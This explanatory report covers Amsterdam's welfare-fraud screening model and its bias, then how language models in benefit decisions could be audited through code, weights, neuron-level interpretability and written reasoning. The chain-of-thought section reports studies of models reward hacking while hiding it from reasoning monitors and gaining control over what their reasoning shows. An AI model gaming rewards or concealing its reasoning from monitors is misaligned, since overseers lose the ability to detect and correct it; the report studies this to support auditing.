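The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last, since a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. Going by the figures, investigators had judged about 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the non-Dutch ones to be worth investigating. When groups differ like this, no realistic model can equalise all four measures. Nobody could be sure the difference was real, because these judgments were partly subjective, as the city admitted.

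The city chose to measure wrong flags as a share of each whole group because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were wrongly flagged about 30% more often than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one.

To correct this, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose investigators had found problems in 270 of 600 Western cases (45%) and 240 of 400 non-Western cases (60%), or 51% overall. If each Western problem case counts as 1.13 cases and each non-Western one as 0.85, and the cases without problems are adjusted the other way, both groups have a problem rate of 51%. The model is then less likely to treat anything associated with nationality as a warning sign.

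On the earlier applications, the correction nearly eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western applicants, and the city's tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the city had corrected only for nationality. The model had already flagged innocent full-time parents more often than other innocent people, and Lighthouse Reports found that this gap grew after the correction.

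### The pilot

In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the model, dates the pilot to April through July, while Lighthouse Reports dates it to June through August. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced caseworkers' screening, but the Pulitzer Center reports that a person also reviewed each application. According to the register, an employee checked every flag before an investigation began.

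The model sent more people to investigators than before, and it was no better than the caseworkers, Lighthouse Reports found, at picking out the applications that deserved it. The bias had also changed direction:

| | Caseworkers | First model | Corrected model, earlier applications | Corrected model, pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality with more wrong flags | Dutch | Non-Dutch | About equal | Dutch |
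| Gender with more wrong flags | Women | Men (14% more) | Men | Women (22% more) |

The extra flags probably arose because investigators had found problems in more than half of the training cases, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained on such data gives scores that are too high for ordinary applicants. If the true rate is 7% and nothing else differs, someone with a score of 0.56 has only about a 9% chance of needing an investigation. Lighthouse Reports concluded that the threshold was probably too low and that the city could easily have raised it.

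The reversed bias is harder to explain. Some of it may be chance, because the pilot was small. Suppose half the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 120 of 800 men and 146 of 800 women, which is 22% more. A gap at least that wide would occur about one time in twelve even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women. New applicants may also have differed from earlier ones in ways that the correction didn't account for.

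The project's manager, Paul de Koning, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating. The team wanted about another year to improve it. Instead, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. He later said he would have found it hard to justify a model with so much bias. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte.

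Screening went back to the caseworkers, although the city's analysis had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. The city promised a report on human bias but has postponed it several times, according to the Pulitzer Center. The Algorithm Register lists Smart Check as out of use. The city last changed the entry in September 2025, but it still describes the model as better than staff at choosing applications to investigate.

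### What readability did for the city

A short list of variables let people examine and dispute specific ones, which few could have done with Rotterdam's 315. The Participation Council could object to the use of age because it knew the city planned to include it. Journalists could make up an applicant and see how changing one fact at a time affected the score. Staff could see which facts had led to a flag, so they knew what to check first.

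But the city discovered the bias by counting wrong flags in each group, not by reading the model, and it could have done the same with any black box. The curve for the number of addresses shows how that number changes the score, but not which groups tend to have several addresses or whether past investigators were quicker to suspect them. Rystrøm and colleagues give a simpler example, a hand-written rule that denies a benefit to anyone unemployed for more than six months. Everyone can read the rule, yet it may discriminate against women on maternity leave.

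Making the model readable couldn't improve its training data either. A black box trained on the same 3,400 investigations would have learned from the same subjective judgments and unusually high share of problem cases. The city could have reduced both faults by investigating a random sample of applicants and having two investigators judge each case independently. That would have meant investigating more people who had done nothing wrong, which the city was trying to avoid.

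Some objections concerned the model's fairness and whether the city should use it, rather than how it worked. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that correcting for nationality could still leave the model unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. The city could test for that, although it would have fewer cases for each smaller group. De Zwart also questioned whether a city should use data on past behaviour to predict what its residents will do. The Participation Council had already called for an end to the project, even though its comments had persuaded the city to use fewer variables.

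## When the decision system contains a language model

Amsterdam's welfare model had 15 variables, and residents could argue about each one. A benefits office that gives a claimant's whole file to a language model has no such list. A language model is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. General-purpose language models can summarise a file, score an application or draft a refusal letter. Cofone and Strandburg treat a model used for any of these tasks as a decision-making system, even when it only produces a written assessment or recommendation.

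Suppose a woman with a back injury claims a disability benefit. Her file has 60 pages of forms, bank statements, hospital records and letters. The office asks a language model for a one-page summary, which a caseworker reads before deciding. In a letter on page 41, a doctor writes that she can't stand for more than ten minutes. The summary's only description of her condition is that she "reports back pain", and the caseworker refuses the claim. Officially a person made the decision, but the claim might have succeeded if the summary had included the doctor's finding.

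### How the summary comes about

The office's program and the model produce the summary in four steps:

1. The program converts the scanned pages into text and adds a prompt, which is a written instruction such as "Summarise the medical evidence in one page".
2. The model calculates a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next.
3. The program picks one of the likely tokens, usually with some randomness, and adds it to the text.
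4. The model and the program repeat steps 2 and 3 until the summary is complete.

A language model generates one token at a time, so a 500-token summary takes 500 rounds of calculation, each of which can depend on the whole 60-page file and the summary so far. Anything in the file might affect the summary, including the order of the documents or a doctor's handwriting. Methods such as SHAP need a fixed set of inputs and a numerical output to divide among them. An analyst could instead remove one document at a time and compare the summaries, but someone would have to judge which differences matter.

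The prompt is part of the decision rule. If a manager changes it to "Summarise the medical evidence and point out any inconsistencies", caseworkers may read more doubts about every claimant, even though nobody has changed the model or the eligibility rules. The supplier may also add instructions that the office never sees.

Rystrøm and colleagues regard this dependence on outsiders as the main difference between general-purpose systems and other black boxes. An agency that trains its own model controls the data and the design. With a general-purpose model, the developer, the hosting company and the agency each control only part of the result, so it is hard to tell whether a fault comes from the training data, the model or the prompt. If the supplier replaces the model in March, the agency may be unable to reproduce a summary from February.

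An agency may also rely on the supplier's general test results without testing the model on its own task. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of New York City's MyCity chatbot, which wrongly told business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. The benefits office couldn't learn from a high score on general tests how often the model's summaries leave out a doctor's letter.

### Releasing the code, the prompt and the weights

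The program around a language model may be short, and it is worth reading. A reviewer might discover that it sends the model only the first 40 pages to save money, so the model never received the letter on page 41. She can also read the office's prompt if the program contains it. But she can learn almost nothing from the code about how the model selects what to include.

Some suppliers release models with open weights, meaning that anyone can download the parameters. X did not publish its model's parameters when it released its recommendation code. The office can run an open-weight model on its own computers, which Rystrøm and colleagues note can let an agency process sensitive data that it couldn't send to an outside supplier. The office can also keep the exact version it used and publish the file's digital fingerprint, so that the supplier can't change the model without the office's knowledge.

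| What the office hands over | What an outsider can learn about the missing letter |
|---|---|
| Program and prompt | Whether the program could have dropped page 41, and what the office asked for |
| Record of the run | The exact text, model version and settings that produced this summary |
| Open weights | How often the letter is missing when the model summarises the file again, and which changes bring it back |
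| Training data, which suppliers rarely publish | What kinds of summary the model learned from |

An auditor could run the same file 100 times with the doctor's letter typed and 100 times with it handwritten and scanned. If the summary mentions the ten-minute limit in 97 of the first set and 81 of the second, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. She could also run this test on a closed model through the supplier's service, but only while the supplier keeps that version available.

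Even with open weights, she has a file that nobody can read directly. The largest model in Google's open-weight Gemma 3 family has 27 billion parameters, and reading one per second would take more than 850 years. To learn why the model left the letter out, she would have to study what its parts do.

### Reading a model's internals

In 2026 several researchers argued that neurons, the units in a network's hidden layers, are easier to understand than most of their field had believed. Many neurons seem to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example, from a model that recognises images, responded to pictures of cats' faces and of the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the theory that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones for unrelated concepts. If that is right, researchers have to train a second model to separate the concepts before they can study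 them.

Cammarata (2026) argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the evidence for superposition. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, a neuron that seemed to detect both cats and cars turned out to respond to a V shape they share. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks most of these apparent mixtures arise because what a neuron detects expands in stages during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters.

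Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity, counted separately) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7% of neurons in another model as interpretable. The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits and depends on what counts as a single job, and Cammarata calls the whole argument a working hypothesis.

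Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, reached a compatible result in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. They describe a neuron that is active for prompts about a password-cracking tool and about the author of a Gospel. The two topics are unrelated except that the tool is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's, and in both cases the neuron adds "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

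They also switched neurons off to see how models recall facts. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented related concepts. So a fact can be interpretable even when it is spread over much of a network.

### From neurons to one decision

The number of neurons involved is still a problem. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper to Cammarata's essay, describes neurons as sparse, meaning that only a small share of them matters for any one token. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a research group tested this on 23 open models. They kept the most active neurons for each token, set the rest to zero, and measured how many they had to keep to limit the rise in the model's prediction error to 2.9%, the rise reported in the Goodfire paper.

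| Model family | Sizes tested (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. For the largest Gemma model, a 500-token summary would involve 143 million active neurons. Even if each had a perfect label, reading the labels at one per second would take four and a half years.

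This count probably overstates an auditor's work. It covers everything the model needs to predict a token almost as well as before, including grammar, while an auditor might care about only one choice of content. According to inneratom-ai, earlier work by the research group Transluce showed that small circuits of neurons can faithfully account for particular behaviours. The test measured only how many neurons a model needs, and inneratom-ai had not yet checked whether 90% of them really have a single function.

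Even with good labels, the auditor would have to find the neurons that represented the doctor's letter and work out why they had too little effect on the summary. She could check her answer by making them more active and seeing whether the summary then mentions the letter. An omission is especially hard to trace because the output contains no token to start from. The letter could have appeared at dozens of points in the summary, and at each one some other token was more likely. None of the neuron studies described here was an attempt to explain an official decision of this kind.

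Critics doubt that the findings have brought such an explanation much closer. *Media Monitor* cites Chris Potts of Stanford, who considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% don't necessarily conflict, because researchers can know what most parts of a network respond to without knowing how they combine. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) adds that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the techniques work on those laboratories' unpublished designs, though some of the techniques probably do.

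Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its original aim of fully breaking models down into understandable parts. It now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months, such as investigating why a model behaved badly in a particular incident (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Such an investigation is closer to what a refused claimant needs, but it requires specialists with access to the model's internals, and an office that refuses thousands of claims couldn't commission one for each.

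Internal study is more practical for an auditor examining the whole system. The benefits office might fine-tune an open model (train it further) on its caseworkers' past summaries. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the originals, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into the fine-tuned models. An auditor might use the same comparison to check whether the office's model had learned from the old summaries to treat certain claimants with suspicion, although a behaviour that nobody trained in deliberately could be harder to find.

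In the same study, most of the methods tested for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. So if a supplier tells the office that its model has forgotten some leaked medical records, the office shouldn't assume that the model no longer contains them.

### Can a model's written reasoning serve as its reasons?

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. For the woman's file, the model might write, "The hospital record confirms an injury, but there is no evidence of how it limits her." This would seem to show her that the model had overlooked the letter, and she could then point the caseworker to page 41.

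Unlike an explanation that the office requests afterwards, a chain of thought can contribute to the answer, because the model writes it first and every later token can depend on it. The later explanation is post-hoc, even though the same model produces it. But in both cases, the model can do some of the work inside its layers without writing it down. Rystrøm and colleagues warn that such explanations may not reflect the real basis of a decision, and that fluent, confident language makes people more likely to accept them.

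Most research on this question comes from AI safety, where developers read chains of thought to catch models that intend to misbehave. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) recommends the method but cautions that it misses some misbehaviour and that developers' later choices could make it ineffective.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes how this can happen. Google analysed a small training run, separate from its production models, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Here a shortcut, or "reward hack", is a way to get a good grade without properly doing the task. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

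| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% of all hacks |

Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run without the penalty, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty was probably the cause. This was only one small run, on a task very different from summarising a benefits file. But the benefits office could easily make a similar mistake. If it trained its model not to mention a claimant's nationality in its reasoning, the mentions might disappear while nationality continued to affect the summaries.

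Chains of thought may also become less informative without any such mistake. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, measured models' ability to solve problems without writing any reasoning and their ability to control what their reasoning shows when prompted to. Both abilities make written reasoning less useful to a reader.

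The first ability increased as the underlying models got better at predicting text, and with some changes to their architecture. The second could increase with reinforcement learning, where a model learns from grades on its attempts, and with training on text written by other models. Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect, because a model that can solve a problem without writing out its steps may still write out its real reasoning. They still expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

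Eight months earlier, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* had found that leading models had little of the second ability, control over their reasoning. Some models already had more of it than people realised. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has very strong control over its reasoning, which nobody noticed at its release because the test didn't exist yet. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at the first ability, solving problems without written reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that this first ability grows as models get better at predicting text, and asks all leading laboratories to publish their figures.

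The trend may be partly reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning carries more information about its output. This helped all three models they tested whose reasoning had become less informative, for example because earlier training had taught the model to hide things from a monitor. It also helped with ordinary models.

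This reward doesn't guarantee that the stated reasons are the real ones. If the reasoning always cites "insufficient medical evidence" before a negative summary, a reader can predict the summary perfectly, even if the model reacted to something else in the file. A developer watching thousands of runs can still use such a signal, but a claimant needs the true reason in their own case. Nor does a plausible substitute satisfy laws that require an explanation of how a decision was actually made.

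The office can still use the chain of thought to decide what to check. If the reasoning mentions missing evidence, someone can check whether the evidence is in the file. If it mentions a gap in the applicant's work history, the office can remove the gap, run the file several times and see whether the summaries change. The refusal letter should then give the reasons a caseworker has confirmed and cite the pages that support them. To confirm a reason, the caseworker has to look at those pages, not just the summary.

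### Keeping the language model away from the decision

The third remedy, an interpretable model, can't replace a language model at reading free text, but the office can divide the work. The language model finds facts in the file, a person checks them, and a hand-coded program or an interpretable model makes the decision. For the woman's claim, the language model would fill in a form like this one:

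| Question | Answer | Where in the file |
|---|---|---|
| How long can she stand? | 10 minutes | Doctor's letter, page 41 |
| How long has the condition lasted? | 14 months | Hospital record, page 22 |
| How much does she have in savings? | €3,200 | Bank statement, page 9 |

The program might then approve anyone who can stand for less than 20 minutes, has had the condition for at least a year and has less than €10,000 in savings. The caseworker can check each answer by opening one page. If the doctor's letter were left out, a summary would still read smoothly, but the first row of the form would be empty, so the caseworker would know to search the file.

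*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (William Jurayj, Nils Holzenberger and Benjamin Van Durme, 2025) tested this division of work on tax law. Language models translated the facts of a case into a formal language, and a separate program calculated the tax by applying rules written in the same language. The method worked much better when the tax rules had already been translated and the language model could see similar cases as examples. The estimated cost of using the best versions, including penalties for their mistakes, was well below the $270 that the average American spends on filing taxes. But the test cases were short, invented descriptions, which are much easier to read than 60 scanned pages.

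In *CHiLL* (2023), Denis Jered McInerney and colleagues similarly combined a language model with an interpretable model. They wrote questions that a clinician might ask about a patient, had the language model answer them from the hospital's notes, and used the answers as variables in a linear model for tasks such as predicting whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days. The linear models did about as well with these answers as with reference labels for the same facts, and their weights mostly matched what doctors would expect. A short list of questions may miss useful information in a patient's notes, but a doctor can read the list and propose another question.

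The office could also use a language model to draft the program itself. The model turns the benefit law into code. A reviewer then compares the code with the law clause by clause and tests the program on invented claimants, as she would if a person had written it. Once the program is in use, the language model plays no part in individual decisions. The reviewer can read and test the code, so it hardly matters that nobody can explain how the model wrote it.

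Extracting facts leaves more of the process opaque, because the language model reads a new file every time. If it gets each of 12 facts right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, about 22% of files will contain at least one mistake. The mistakes may also mainly affect people with handwritten letters or documents in another language. A caseworker who opens page 41 can confirm the ten-minute limit, but she won't learn that a later letter on page 52 gives it as half an hour unless the form lists every relevant passage. She may also stop checking after a few hundred correct forms. The office can measure these problems by having people read a random sample of complete files without seeing the model's answers.

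The division of work fails when answering a question on the form amounts to making the decision. Suppose the law also requires that a claimant has made "reasonable efforts" to find suitable work. If the language model has to fill in whether her efforts were reasonable, the hand-coded program merely passes on the model's judgment. The model could instead fill in how many jobs she applied for, when, and how the employers replied, leaving the caseworker to decide whether her efforts were reasonable.
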